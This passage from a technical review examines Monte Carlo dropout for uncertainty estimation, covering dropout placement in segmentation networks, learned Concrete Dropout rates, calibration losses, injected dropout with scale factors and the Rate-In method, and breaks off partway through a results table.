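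Dropping blocks of layers works only where a skip connection carries the features past the dropped block. At prediction time, Zhang and colleagues also had to keep all blocks that reduce the resolution, because dropping them harmed the uncertainty estimates. A segmentation network has several such blocks, which limits the use of block dropout.

More disagreement between dropout passes tends to pull the averaged probabilities away from 0 and 1, which helps if the network is overconfident but hurts if it is underconfident. Wong and colleagues found that SegResNet was underconfident on all three tumour regions with channel masks at a rate of 0.2. Too much noise could explain this, but they tested no other mask or rate.

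*Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation via Monte-Carlo Frequency Dropout* proposes a different mask. A Fourier transform rewrites a feature map as a sum of waves, from broad variations to fine detail. Frequency dropout removes some of these waves and transforms the rest back into a map. If X is the input, W the convolution's weights, b its bias and D the mask, the two versions are

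$$\text{ordinary: } \sigma\big([X*W]\odot D+b\big), \qquad \text{frequency: } \sigma\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(\mathcal F[X*W]\odot D)+b\big),$$

where ∗ is convolution, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, $\mathcal F$ is the Fourier transform and σ is the non-linear function. Ordinary dropout makes isolated holes in the map, which can create false edges. A missing wave changes the whole map slightly and leaves most structures recognisable.

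The paper describes the variation from frequency dropout as unaffected by the scale of the feature values. This can be true only within a single feature map, where ordinary dropout disturbs large values most and frequency dropout spreads its noise more evenly. If every value in the map doubles, the noise doubles under both kinds of dropout.

### Four strategies on brain tumours

Jungo, Balsiger and Reyes (2020), in *Analyzing the Quality and Challenges of Uncertainty Estimations for Brain Tumor Segmentation*, compared dropout placements by calibration as well as accuracy. They trained a U-Net on 100 patients from BraTS 2018, selected models on 25 and tested them on 160. One version had dropout at a rate of 0.05 after every convolution. Two others, based on earlier work including Bayesian SegNet, had dropout at a rate of 0.5 only before pooling and after upsampling, one at all four changes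 of resolution and the other at the two deepest. The fourth used Concrete dropout, which learns its rates. They also trained an ensemble of ten networks for comparison.

The amount of dropout differs greatly between these versions. A U-Net of this shape has roughly 18 convolutions. If every position contributed equally to the small-noise formula, a rate of 0.05 at all 18 would give a total of about 1, a rate of 0.5 at four positions would give 4, and 0.5 at eight positions would give 8. The comparison therefore tests the amount of dropout as much as its position.

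The table gives the mean ECE per patient in percent, calculated only on voxels inside the brain. The first figure in each cell is for the full network and the second for the average over dropout passes.

| Dropout | Whole tumour | Tumour core | Enhancing tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 after every convolution | 1.059 / 1.016 | 0.853 / 0.805 | 0.309 / 0.284 |
| 0.5 at the two deepest changes of resolution | 0.942 / 0.922 | 0.830 / 0.830 | 0.280 / 0.275 |
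| 0.5 at all four changes of resolution | 1.606 / 1.014 | 1.086 / 1.060 | 0.381 / 0.462 |
| Learned rates | 0.984 / 0.952 | 0.802 / 0.785 | 0.278 / 0.270 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.893 | 0.749 | 0.275 |

In Jungo and colleagues' results, moderate dropout, at the two deepest levels, was better on every measure for the whole tumour, but not for the tumour core or enhancing tumour. With averaging, light dropout gave a lower ECE than moderate dropout on the tumour core (0.805% against 0.830%) and a higher Dice coefficient on enhancing tumour (0.693 against 0.690). These results contradict their statement that moderate dropout outperformed both light and heavy dropout on all metrics. The differences in favour of light dropout are small, but so are most of those in favour of moderate dropout.

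Heavy dropout did clearly worse. With averaging, its Dice coefficient for the tumour core was 0.716, against 0.765 for light and 0.769 for moderate dropout. Heavy dropout also made the result depend more on sampling. For the whole tumour, averaging raised the Dice coefficient from 0.817 to 0.874 and lowered the ECE by more than a third, but for the enhancing tumour it raised the ECE by about a fifth. Wong and colleagues found that averaging hardly changed a segmentation at a dropout rate of 0.2, but this doesn't extend to heavy dropout.

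The earlier study by Jungo and Reyes likewise found worse calibration with heavy dropout on skin lesions. Averaging reduced the ECE with heavy dropout only from 9.4% to 8.8%, still higher than with light dropout. They also tried intermediate strategies on both datasets and report, without giving figures, that more dropout made the results worse.

Neither study shows which placement gives the best spread between passes. Both used the entropy of the averaged probability as the uncertainty score, and in the 2020 study its overlap with the errors for the whole tumour ranged only from 0.431 to 0.435 across the four strategies with averaging. Comparing mutual information or variance might have shown clearer differences between the placements.

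The results varied much more between patients than between placements. Predictions were well calibrated for only 36% of patients for the whole tumour, and 38% for each of the other two regions. The networks were underconfident for 39% of patients and overconfident for 25% for the whole tumour, compared with 21% and 41% for the enhancing tumour. The ensemble had a similar problem. Moving dropout changes the noise for all patients at once, so it can't easily correct predictions that are underconfident for one patient and overconfident for another.

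Jungo and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty could flag patients with a failed segmentation. The mean uncertainty per patient identified failures about as well as guessing, partly because every tumour has uncertain voxels along its boundary and larger tumours have more of them. Giving less weight to the boundary helped, and a model that used 102 features of the uncertainty map, including its shape, did best. For this use, how the map was summarised mattered more than the dropout strategy. Jungo and colleagues advise using an ensemble where resources allow, and otherwise choosing dropout mainly for its benefit as a training technique.

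### Encoder, decoder or both

The frequency dropout study varied the position and rate of dropout together. It added dropout to trained networks without retraining them. The dropout went after each encoder step, after each decoder step except the output, or in both sets of positions. The tests covered 36 prostate MRI scans, 37 liver CT scans and 40 chest X-rays, with rates of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32 and 30 passes. The study used the standard deviation between passes as the uncertainty score and compared it with the full network's errors using UCE.

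The best dropout rate depended on the organ and the position. Higher rates generally worked better for the liver and lower rates for the lungs. For liver tumours, higher rates worked better in the encoder and lower rates in the decoder. The best position depended on the type of dropout. In the liver tests and most of the prostate tests, ordinary dropout did better in the encoder or throughout the network, while frequency dropout did better in the decoder. On the X-rays, frequency dropout performed about equally well at all positions.

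Frequency dropout had better-calibrated uncertainty than ordinary dropout in all tasks when each mask used its best configuration. The largest difference in accuracy was on liver tumours, where the full network had a Dice coefficient of 0.606. Ordinary dropout lowered it by 11.7% after 30 passes, and frequency dropout raised it by 3.5%. For the other structures, the changes were about 1% or less.

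The winning scores are probably too good, because each mask had 18 combinations of rate and position and the study describes no separate data for choosing the best one. The standard deviation across passes is also not an estimate of the error rate. If all passes give a pixel a probability of 0.5, the standard deviation is zero, although the prediction is wrong about half the time. Settings that inflate the spread to make up for ambiguity in the images can therefore score better on UCE.

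A sensor calibration system for vehicles also needed different rates at different positions. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration* (2025) uses a rate of 0.25 in the backbone, which extracts features. In the head, which turns those features into a prediction, the best rate was 0.05 on one dataset and 0.10 on another. This and the liver tumour result suggest that dropout often needs a higher rate in earlier layers, perhaps because later layers average out some of the noise.

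*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* tested dropout placement in retinal vessel segmentation, dropping whole channels and using mutual information to detect errors. The AUROC was 0.72 with dropout after each encoder block, 0.76 with dropout after each decoder block, and 0.77 with a single dropout layer between the decoder and the final convolution. Encoder dropout produced more uncertainty despite its lower AUROC. The paper's explanation is that noise from the encoder passes through the whole decoder and spreads over regions without errors.

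Encoder dropout gave higher uncertainty, which seems to conflict with the idea that early dropout needs a higher rate. The type of mask may explain this, because later layers can average out the loss of single activations but not the loss of an entire channel, which is missing at every spatial position. The encoder and decoder variants also had several dropout layers, while the preferred variant had only one, so the variants differed in the amount of noise as well as in where dropout was placed.

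The gaps between 0.72, 0.76 and 0.77 are too small to show which placement is best, because another split of the data could have changed the order. In five-fold cross-validation on the 20 training images, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.057. In other experiments in the same paper, Monte Carlo dropout scored between 0.722 and 0.850 on the same dataset.

If dropout is placed directly before a final 1 × 1 convolution, the earlier formula for dropout before the last linear layer gives the exact variance of the class score at each pixel in a single pass. The paper doesn't use this property. In this position, masks on single activations and masks on whole channels give the same variance at each pixel, and differ only in whether the scores at different pixels vary together.

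### One dropout layer or many

In theory, a network doesn't need noise in every layer. Sharma and Farquhar (2022) prove in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* that n random biases are enough for a sufficiently flexible network to represent any distribution over n outputs, because the other layers can reshape the noise. In their experiments, networks with randomness in only some layers matched or beat fully random ones, but the best choice of layers varied with the inference method. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but dropout training may not find them. Ordinary dropout also fixes the form and rate of the noise in advance.

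*The Relevance of Bayesian Layer Positioning to Model Uncertainty* (2018) similarly found that one or two Bayesian layers near the output did better than a fully Bayesian network. The experiments used a small image network in active learning, where people use a model's uncertainty to choose which examples to label next. The paper leaves large networks and segmentation to future work.

Other results favour more layers. In *RBUE*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) replaced dropout with random rectified linear units, which sometimes let negative values through. On small photographs from 200 classes, the ECE was 0.04 with random units throughout the network and 0.06 with them in only the first or only the last layer. All three versions had 63% accuracy. A network without randomness also had an ECE of 0.06, so a single random layer brought no visible benefit. However, Xia and colleagues give the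 values to only two decimals, and their random units are not the same as dropout.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) compared dropout throughout the network with dropout in the last layer only. On data about clicks on online advertisements, both had among the lowest calibration errors as the researchers corrupted the inputs more strongly, but dropout throughout the network did better. With last-layer dropout, every pass uses the same features and changes only how the network combines them. If an unfamiliar object produces the same features as a familiar one, last-layer dropout cannot distinguish them, whereas earlier dropout might change the features themselves.

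Placing dropout in a single late layer can save computation. *On the Compactness, Efficiency, and Representation of 3D Convolutional Networks* (2017), a brain segmentation study with this design, points out that software could compute the features before that layer once and reuse them for every pass.

The number of active dropout layers can also be changed without retraining. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) compares dropout in all layers with dropout in the last layer only, using the same trained networks and 100 passes each. It states that the uncertainty score depends on both the active layers and their rates. A threshold such as "review everything above 0.1" therefore applies only to the dropout placement it was chosen for.

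### Which results can be compared

The studies often appear to disagree because they measured different things.

| Study | Placements | Measure | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and colleagues | Six, from one to eight layers | Segmentation overlap | Central four units |
| Jungo and colleagues | Every convolution, or some changes of resolution | ECE of the averaged probability | Two deepest levels in most cases |
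| *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation via Monte-Carlo Frequency Dropout* | Encoder, decoder or both | UCE of the spread | Varied with task, mask and rate |
| *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* | Encoder, decoder or after the decoder | AUROC of mutual information | After the decoder, by a small margin |
| Xia and colleagues | First layer, last layer or all layers | ECE of the averaged probability | All layers |

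In Bayesian SegNet and both brain tumour studies, a dropout rate of 0.5 at many positions harmed the network. In Bayesian SegNet, dropout after all eight units reduced the overlap on the training images from 92.7% without dropout to 80.6%. In the brain tumour studies, Dice coefficients were lower and ECE was higher on test data. These results don't rule out using a low rate in every layer.

A dropout layer can do little to reduce overfitting and still produce a spread that ranks errors well. This may reconcile two results for late dropout. Dropout before the classifier barely improved the overlap in Bayesian SegNet, while a single layer in almost the same position had the highest AUROC on retinal vessels. Wong and colleagues also found that a high AUROC does not imply good calibration.

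A fair test of position would hold the amount of noise constant. Otherwise, a placement can perform better just because the chosen rate suits it. One could adjust the rate for each placement until the average variance on validation images is the same for all of them, then compare accuracy, calibration and error detection on new patients, with several training runs per placement. The frequency dropout study came closest, because it tried six rates at each position, but it compared the best settings rather than settings with equal noise.

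## Can a network learn its own dropout rates?

Concrete Dropout, by Gal and colleagues, adjusts each layer's dropout rate along with the weights during training, so one training run replaces a search over many combinations of rates. The method needs an objective for which a rate of zero isn't automatically best, and a mask whose effect changes smoothly with the rate.

### The training objective

For a network with L dropout layers and N training examples, the method minimises

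$$-\frac1M\sum_{i\in S}\log P(y_i\mid x_i,m_i)\;+\;\frac1N\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big[\frac{s^2(1-p_\ell)}{2}\lVert W_\ell\rVert^2-K_\ell\,h(p_\ell)\Big],$$

where S is a random batch of M examples and $m_i$ the masks drawn for example i. For layer ℓ, $p_\ell$ is the dropout rate, $W_\ell$ the weight matrix and $K_\ell$ the number of units that the mask acts on. The function h is the entropy used earlier for class probabilities. The constant s, the prior length scale, expresses how strongly the user expects small weights before seeing any data.

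The first term measures how badly the network fits the data while its masks are on. It usually pushes the rates down, as in Gal's linear regression. The second term penalises large weights. In software that divides the surviving outputs by 1 − p, it becomes $s^2\lVert W_\ell\rVert^2/(2(1-p_\ell))$, which also pushes the rates down. Only the entropy term pushes low rates up. Ordinary dropout training can omit this term because it is constant when the rate is fixed.

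The slope of h is log((1 − p)/p), which is positive below 0.5, zero at 0.5 and negative above it. The entropy term therefore pushes every rate towards 0.5, with a strength of (K/N) log((1 − p)/p). Doubling the width of a layer doubles the push, and ten times as much data reduces it to a tenth.

A simplified case shows the size of the effect. Suppose the data-fit term worsens at a constant slope c as the rate rises, and ignore the weight penalty. The two forces balance at

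$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{cN/K}}.$$

With c = 0.1 and 512 units, the learned rate is 0.45 for 1,000 examples, 0.12 for 10,000 and less than 0.0001 for 50,000. With 1,024 units, the rate for 10,000 examples is 0.27. In a real network the slope changes as the weights adapt, so these values show only the direction and rough strength of the effect.

### Why an on-off mask has no usable gradient

To draw an on-off mask at dropout rate p, a program can pick a random number u between 0 and 1 for each unit and drop the unit if u exceeds 1 − p. If u = 0.7, the unit stays at a rate of 0.2 and also at 0.21, so this small change has no effect on the loss and the gradient is zero. When the rate passes 0.3, the unit is dropped and the loss jumps, so it has no gradient at that point. The loss averaged over all possible masks does change smoothly with the rate, but training uses only a few masks at a time. Gal and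 colleagues tried a standard estimator that works with on-off samples and found its results too variable to train with.

They replaced the on-off variable with a continuous one from the Concrete distribution:

$$\tilde z=\text{sigmoid}\left(\frac1t\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),\qquad \text{sigmoid}(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

The temperature t controls how close the values are to 0 or 1. A value near 1 means the unit is dropped, the reverse of the usual mask, so the code multiplies the unit's output by (1 − z̃)/(1 − p).

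With p = 0.2, u = 0.7 and t = 0.1 (the temperature in their code), the two logarithms are −1.386 and 0.847, which add up to −0.539. Dividing by 0.1 gives −5.39, and the sigmoid of that is 0.0045. The program multiplies the unit's output by 0.9955/0.8 = 1.244, almost the 1.25 that an ordinary mask would give a surviving unit.

This time a small change in the rate does change z̃. The slope of z̃ with respect to p is z̃(1 − z̃)/(t p(1 − p)), which is 0.28 here. For u = 0.79, just below the threshold of 0.8, z̃ is 0.35 and the slope is 14. Most of the gradient therefore comes from units close to the threshold.

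### What the rates did in small networks

Gal and colleagues repeated the straight-line experiment from Gal's thesis, with three runs per dataset size. The rates were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, higher than in the thesis. The network's estimate of the noise approached the true standard deviation of 1.

They also tested a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on nine regression datasets from the public UCI collection, which have 308 to 45,730 examples each. The input layer's rate always fell to almost zero. The small number of input features, only 4 to 16, helps explain this, because it makes the push from the objective's entropy term weak. A dropped input may also carry information that no other input can replace.

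The learned rates did not clearly beat hand-tuned dropout on these nine datasets. Their test likelihood was at first worse on eight, but after a final adjustment of the estimated noise level, it was better on four and worse on five. So the noise estimate affected the result at least as much as the choice of rates did. Prediction errors were lower than with hand-tuned dropout on five datasets, higher on three and equal on one.

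On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network with three hidden layers that learned its own dropout rates reached 98.6% accuracy, the same as with hand-tuned dropout. As the training set grew, the rates in the first two layers fell to zero, while those in the third hidden layer and the output layer changed little. The second and third hidden layers had the same width and prior, so the difference must come from how much noise each could tolerate. Larger networks learned higher rates in every layer except the first.

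Learned rates can also adjust as a dataset grows. In a task where an agent balances a pendulum on a cart, the rates fell as the agent collected data, and the agent earned the same reward as it did with a fixed rate of 0.1.

### Road scenes and seismic images

Gal and colleagues tested segmentation on the CamVid road scenes with DenseNet, a network that passes each layer's features to many later layers. The mean overlap was 65.8% without dropout, 67.2% with a hand-tuned rate of 0.2 and 67.4% with learned rates. Both dropout versions averaged over passes. The network with learned rates also had the smallest root mean square calibration error, but Gal and colleagues plot these errors without giving the values.

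Initial dropout rates from 0.05 to 0.5 led to similar final rates. The final rates were highest in the second and last layers and almost zero in the first and middle layers. Bayesian SegNet, which has a different architecture, did best with dropout in its central layers, so neither pattern can be assumed to hold for other networks.

Later comparisons found that learning the rates improved calibration less. On street scenes, learned rates had no advantage over a fixed rate of 0.5 after temperature scaling. On brain tumours, they came close to the best hand-set placement.

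In *Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Geophysical Applications*, Mosser and Zabihi Naeini (2021) trained a U-Net to find faults, the fractures along which rock layers have shifted. They tested it on 400 synthetic seismic volumes, with and without added noise. SWAG, one of the alternatives, draws sets of weights from a distribution fitted to the weights the network had at different points in training.

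| Method | ECE, clean | Overlap, clean | ECE, noisy | Overlap, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network without dropout | 0.92% | 0.52 | 1.51% | 0.24 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.90% | 0.55 | 1.48% | 0.33 |
| Learned dropout rates | 1.00% | 0.51 | 1.55% | 0.29 |
| SWAG | 0.97% | 0.51 | 1.55% | 0.26 |

Learned dropout had the highest ECE on clean data and tied for the highest on noisy data. It did find more of the faults in the noisy data than the plain network did. The differences in ECE are small, and because faults fill only a few percent of each volume, the score mostly reflects the background. The study included no version of the network with a fixed dropout rate, so it can't show whether learning the rates helped.

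Learned dropout showed a more serious weakness on the real seismic surveys. One survey contains a salt dome, which was absent from the training data. The ensemble and SWAG had high epistemic uncertainty there, as they should, but learned dropout had only aleatoric uncertainty, so a user who relied on mutual information to find unfamiliar rock would have missed the dome.

The implementation may have contributed. Mosser and Zabihi Naeini set the temperature to 2/3 and credit this value to Gal and colleagues, whose code uses 0.1. At a dropout rate of 0.2, only about 7% of the relaxed mask values lie between 0.1 and 0.9 at a temperature of 0.1, but nearly half do at 2/3. These soft masks vary less between passes than on-off masks with the same average. They also fit the theory poorly, because the entropy term assumes masks that are nearly on or off. The paper also describes the dropout placement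 inconsistently, as after every convolution in one passage and after the second of each pair in another.

### What the user still chooses

Concrete Dropout learns the dropout rates, but the strength of its penalty has to be set by hand. For numerical outputs, the code by Gal and colleagues needs a coefficient of s²/(τN) on the penalty for the size of the weights and 2/(τN) on the entropy term, where s is the length scale, τ is the inverse of the noise variance and N is the number of training examples. Only N is known in advance. Gal and colleagues set s by hand for each UCI dataset and chose it from six values for MNIST.

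On CamVid, they weighted the entropy term by 0.01 × N × H × W, where H and W are the image's height and width. This formula is probably a mistake, because the objective divides by the amount of data rather than multiplying by it. Either way, they chose the factor of 0.01 by hand.

Other users treat the penalty as a separate setting. Cini, D'Eramo and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Weighted Q-Learning*, give the weights and the entropy independent coefficients. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes a model with 25 learned rates and an entropy coefficient of 0.001. The model's data-fit term is a relative error, not a likelihood, so the Bayesian derivation no longer determines the entropy coefficient.

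Choosing the coefficient can matter as much as choosing the rate it replaces. In the simplified formula, multiplying the entropy term by λ changes the exponent to cN/(λK). For 512 units and 10,000 examples, λ = 10 raises the learned rate from 0.12 to 0.45, and λ = 0.1 lowers it to about three in a billion. Still, one or two coefficients shared by all layers are much easier to tune than a separate rate for each layer. Testing five candidate coefficients takes five training runs, however many layers have dropout.

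The user also chooses where dropout may occur. Training can effectively remove a dropout layer by reducing its rate to almost zero, but it can't add one. The crash model's designers, for instance, placed three dropout layers in each of its eight main blocks and one more near the input. After training, the rates are the same for every input, familiar or not, unless another method adjusts them.

### A bound on likelihood does not measure calibration

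Multiplied by −N, the objective is a lower bound on the log-probability that the Bayesian model gives to the training data. The gap between the bound and the true value depends on how well dropout can approximate the posterior, which changes with the dropout rate. The rate with the best bound may therefore not have the best calibration, as in the one-layer network analysed earlier. The objective also doesn't include held-out data, which a manual search would use to compare rates.

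Xu and colleagues make a similar point about Bayesian networks that learn a variance for every weight. Rescaling these networks' outputs after training can substantially improve their uncertainty estimates, so optimising the bound alone does not always calibrate them.

For numerical outputs, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) warns that training on the Gaussian likelihood fits the aleatoric part, and that adding the epistemic part afterwards most likely makes the total inaccurate. With dropout, one cause is double counting. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1, the predictions from different passes have a variance of 0.25, and their average is correct. A single pass then has a mean squared error of 1.25, so training sets the noise estimate to 1.25. Adding the variance between passes again gives 1.50, although the averaged prediction has a mean squared error of 1.

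### Training against calibration error

Some researchers add a calibration term to the training loss instead. In *An Uncertainty-aware Loss Function for Training Neural Networks with Calibrated Predictions*, Shamsi, Asgharnezhad and colleagues (2021) combine cross-entropy loss with ECE or predictive entropy. They report less overlap between the uncertainties of correct and incorrect predictions.

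In *CLUE* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2025), the entropy version had a higher ECE than cross-entropy alone on all four image benchmarks, for example 0.38 against 0.22 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The form of the penalty may explain this. As printed in a later paper by members of the same group, the loss adds the entropy of every prediction, so it rewards confidence even when the prediction is wrong.

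That later paper, *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues, 2025), uses the loss to guide three automatic search methods, which choose two dropout rates and the sizes of two hidden layers in a small classifier. ECE was lower than with ordinary Monte Carlo dropout in 20 of 21 comparisons. On heart scans with features from one pretrained network, it fell from 1.22% to between 0.58% and 1.13%.

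For those heart scans, however, the three searches chose different rates for the two layers: 0.40 and 0.17, 0.22 and 0.39, and 0.50 and 0.24. Accuracy also rose slightly, and the searches changed the layer sizes along with the rates, so the better calibration may not come from the rates at all.

Calibration error may be a weak guide for choosing a dropout rate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025), which studies how models judge whether two text records describe the same thing, chose rates by their expected calibration error (ECE) on validation data. It found no clear optimum on any dataset, and only very high rates made ECE worse. The best rates were mostly above 0.5 and varied widely between datasets. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) addresses this kind of sensitivity with masks that adapt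 their sparsity to reduce manual tuning.

Other losses compare uncertainty with correctness directly. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier one that rewards the share of predictions that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. The counts have no useful gradient, so the loss uses smooth approximations of them. Xu and colleagues object that this earlier loss treats a slightly overconfident error much like an extremely overconfident one. Their own loss measures each prediction's normalised distance δ from its target region and applies a penalty of −log(1 − δ), which is 0.11 when δ is 0.1 and 2.3 when δ is 0.9. They developed it for networks that learn a variance for every weight, not for dropout.

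*Multiclass Alignment of Confidence and Certainty for Network Calibration* (2023) uses dropout and adds a term that aligns each class's confidence with its certainty across passes. It runs the feature extractor only once per input to reduce computation.

CLUE keeps the dropout rate at 0.3 and trains the weights so that uncertainty matches the loss:

$$\alpha E+(1-\alpha)(E-u)^2,$$

where E is the ordinary loss for one example, u its uncertainty and α a weight between 0 and 1. In predicting taxi fares, Mendes and colleagues reduced the ECE from 0.28 to 0.02 compared with training on squared error, but each round of training took 6,221 seconds instead of 1,708. Image classification improved less. On CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.15, while a competing method without this loss reached 0.11. On ImageNet it stayed at 0.22.

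The formula may explain why numerical predictions benefit more. If E is the squared error and u is the variance, the average squared gap between them is smallest when u equals the expected squared error, which is the right target. The spread between passes then reflects noise in the data as well as epistemic uncertainty.

For classification, the calibration term can favour predictions that are too cautious. If entropy is the measure of uncertainty, a prediction that gives every class the same probability always has a gap of zero, because its loss equals its entropy whatever the label. Suppose 90% of the pixels with a certain appearance are tumour. With equal weights on both terms and natural logarithms, the total loss is lowest at a predicted tumour probability of about 0.73, not 0.9. This effect can help an overconfident network, but it can also make a well-calibrated one underconfident.

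Any loss that measures calibration on the training examples becomes less informative when the network overfits. If a network has memorised its training images, its predictions on them are almost always correct and confident, so its loss, its entropy and the gap between them are all close to zero. It may still be badly overconfident on new patients, and only held-out data can show this.

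## Can dropout be added, adjusted or rescaled after training?

Many users start from a network that someone else has trained, often without dropout, and lack the data or computing time to retrain it. They can still insert dropout layers at prediction time, adjust the dropout rates for each image, or multiply the final uncertainty estimate by a fitted number. These methods take much less computation than retraining, but they correct different faults.

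### Injected dropout needs a scale factor

Injected dropout adds dropout at prediction time to a network trained without it. Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza proposed it in 2020, and Wong and colleagues used it for one of their two tumour networks. *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Fumera and Roli, 2023) compared it with ordinary Monte Carlo dropout on regression tasks.

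Training with dropout produces weights that tolerate missing units. If a network was trained without it, errors can grow quickly as the rate of dropout injected afterwards rises, so the user has to keep that rate low. But a low rate gives a small spread. By the small-noise formula, a rate of 0.005 gives one-fiftieth of the variance that 0.2 would give with the same weights and layers, and about a seventh of the standard deviation.

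Ledda and colleagues therefore adjust the size of the uncertainty separately from the rate. They multiply every variance $s_i^2$ by one factor C, which they choose to minimise the NLL on validation data. Leaving out a constant, this gives

$$\text{NLL}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{(y_i-\bar y_i)^2}{2C s_i^2}+\tfrac12\log(C s_i^2)\right], \qquad C=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(y_i-\bar y_i)^2}{s_i^2},$$

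where the second formula follows from setting the derivative with respect to C to zero. The best C is the average ratio of squared error to predicted variance. If the errors are typically seven times the standard deviation, C is about 49, and every standard deviation grows by a factor of √49 = 7.

The factor also changes which dropout rate looks best. With the best C in place, the NLL becomes

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\log\left(\frac1N\sum_i\frac{(y_i-\bar y_i)^2}{s_i^2}\right)+\frac1{2N}\sum_i\log s_i^2.$$

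Doubling every variance lowers the second term and raises the third by the same amount, so the overall size of the spread no longer matters. The search now favours rates that give an accurate averaged prediction and a large spread on the examples where the errors are large.

C needs to be recalculated when the number of passes changes. A variance estimated from only a few passes is noisy, and dividing by it inflates the average ratio. If the outputs are normally distributed, C comes out 29% too large with 10 passes and 7% too large with 30.

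### The best NLL can leave intervals badly calibrated

Because C is an average of ratios, a few examples with a large error and a tiny spread can dominate it. Suppose the ratio averages 1 for 99 out of 100 examples and is 901 for the last one. C is then 10, and 99 examples get intervals that are 3.2 times too wide. Leaving out terms that don't depend on C, the NLL is still lower with C = 10 (1.65) than with C = 1 (5), because the one confident error adds so much to the NLL when C = 1.

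Ledda and colleagues measure calibration by the miscalibration area. They compare many nominal levels, such as 10%, 50% and 90%, with the share of true values that fall inside the corresponding intervals, and average the absolute differences. An area of zero means perfect calibration, and the worst value is 0.5, which occurs if the intervals contain all of the true values or none of them.

To reduce this area, they start from C and search for a "relaxed" factor that makes the signed gaps average zero. In the example with 100 cases, the relaxed factor would be close to 1. But gaps of opposite sign can cancel, so intervals that are too wide at one level and too narrow at another could also pass this test.

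### Results on small datasets and crowds

Ledda and colleagues first tested 15 dropout rates, from 0.001 to 0.5, on eight small regression datasets, using networks with one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units. At the lowest rates, the predictions were accurate, but the unscaled NLL was almost always very poor. With the scale factor, the NLL deteriorated far less.

Injected dropout was also more accurate on average than dropout used in training, probably because, as the researchers acknowledge, such small networks underfit when they train with dropout. The comparison therefore favours injection. For dropout used in training, the unscaled uncertainty was sometimes as well calibrated as the scaled uncertainty, or better.

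The second set of tests was on crowd counting, in which a network estimates a density map from a surveillance image and adds up its pixels to count the people. The tests used five benchmark scenes, with dropout before every convolution except the first. The counting error grew exponentially over the earlier range of rates, so the researchers limited the rates to between 0.001 and 0.01. Wong and colleagues' tumour network still segmented well at an injected rate of 0.2, so networks differ in how much dropout they tolerate.

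Even within this narrow range, the counting error rose with the rate in three scenes and fell in the other two. The scaled NLL was much better than the unscaled NLL and varied much less across rates. The small-noise formula predicts this stability because, when all layers share one rate, raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 multiplies every variance by about ten, and the fitted C falls to about a tenth of its value, which cancels the change.

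Calibration was worse. With the NLL-based factor, the miscalibration area was above 0.3 in most cases. The relaxed factor brought coverage much closer to the nominal levels in all five scenes and raised the NLL only slightly.

The calibration results may be unreliable because the paper's formula for the intervals multiplies by the variance instead of the standard deviation. This may be only a misprint, but if the code does the same, the width of the intervals depends on the units of the output, which could by itself produce a large miscalibration area.

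The crowd-counting tests also didn't include a network trained with dropout, so the evidence that injection can match training with dropout comes only from the small networks. C compares the spread with the whole error, including noise in the data, so the scaled variance estimates total uncertainty, although Ledda and colleagues present it as epistemic.

Results for segmentation are less encouraging. In *Post Training Uncertainty Calibration of Deep Networks For Medical Image Segmentation*, adding dropout to a finished network without further training typically made calibration worse. Retraining the layers that follow the new dropout always helped, but no single learning rate worked well across datasets and networks. The study did not fit a scale factor to the injected dropout, so it doesn't show whether one would have been enough.

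### Rate-In: a new rate for every layer and input

Injected dropout with one rate gives the same amount of dropout to robust and sensitive layers. Rate-In, the method by Zeevi and colleagues, chooses a separate rate for each layer and each input at prediction time, and needs no labels. It estimates how much information about the input image a layer's output still carries after dropout. (The measure is again mutual information, but between the image and the layer's output, not the disagreement between passes.) The information loss in layer ℓ is

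$$\Delta_\ell = 1-\frac{I_\ell^{\text{drop}}}{I_\ell^{\text{full}}},$$

where the two terms are the information with and without dropout. For one input, the loop runs as follows:

1. Apply dropout to the first layer at a starting rate.
2. Estimate the information loss.
3. Lower the rate if the loss is above a threshold ε, and raise it if the loss is below.
4. Repeat until the loss is within 0.01 of the threshold, or for at most 30 rounds.
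5. Move to the next layer, which now receives the noise from the layers before it.
6. Keep all the rates fixed and run the usual 30 passes.

With a threshold of 0.10, a layer that keeps 1.7 of 2.0 bits has lost 15%, so its dropout rate goes down, while a layer that has lost only 4% gets a higher rate. In tests on synthetic data, the final rates did not depend on the starting rate.

The loop compares each layer with the original image, so losses accumulate from layer to layer. In the synthetic tests, the first hidden layer sometimes lost so much information that the second exceeded the threshold even with a dropout rate of zero. The order of the layers therefore affects which ones get any dropout.

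### Accuracy on small medical images

Zeevi and colleagues added dropout after every residual block of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and tested it on small medical images from TissueMNIST (kidney cells), PathMNIST (colorectal tissue) and BloodMNIST (blood cells). Each table cell gives the accuracy with Rate-In, then the accuracy with a constant dropout rate.

| Dataset | No dropout | Setting 0.05 | Setting 0.10 | Setting 0.20 |
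|---|---|---|---|---|
| TissueMNIST | 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.53 | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.48 / 0.09 |
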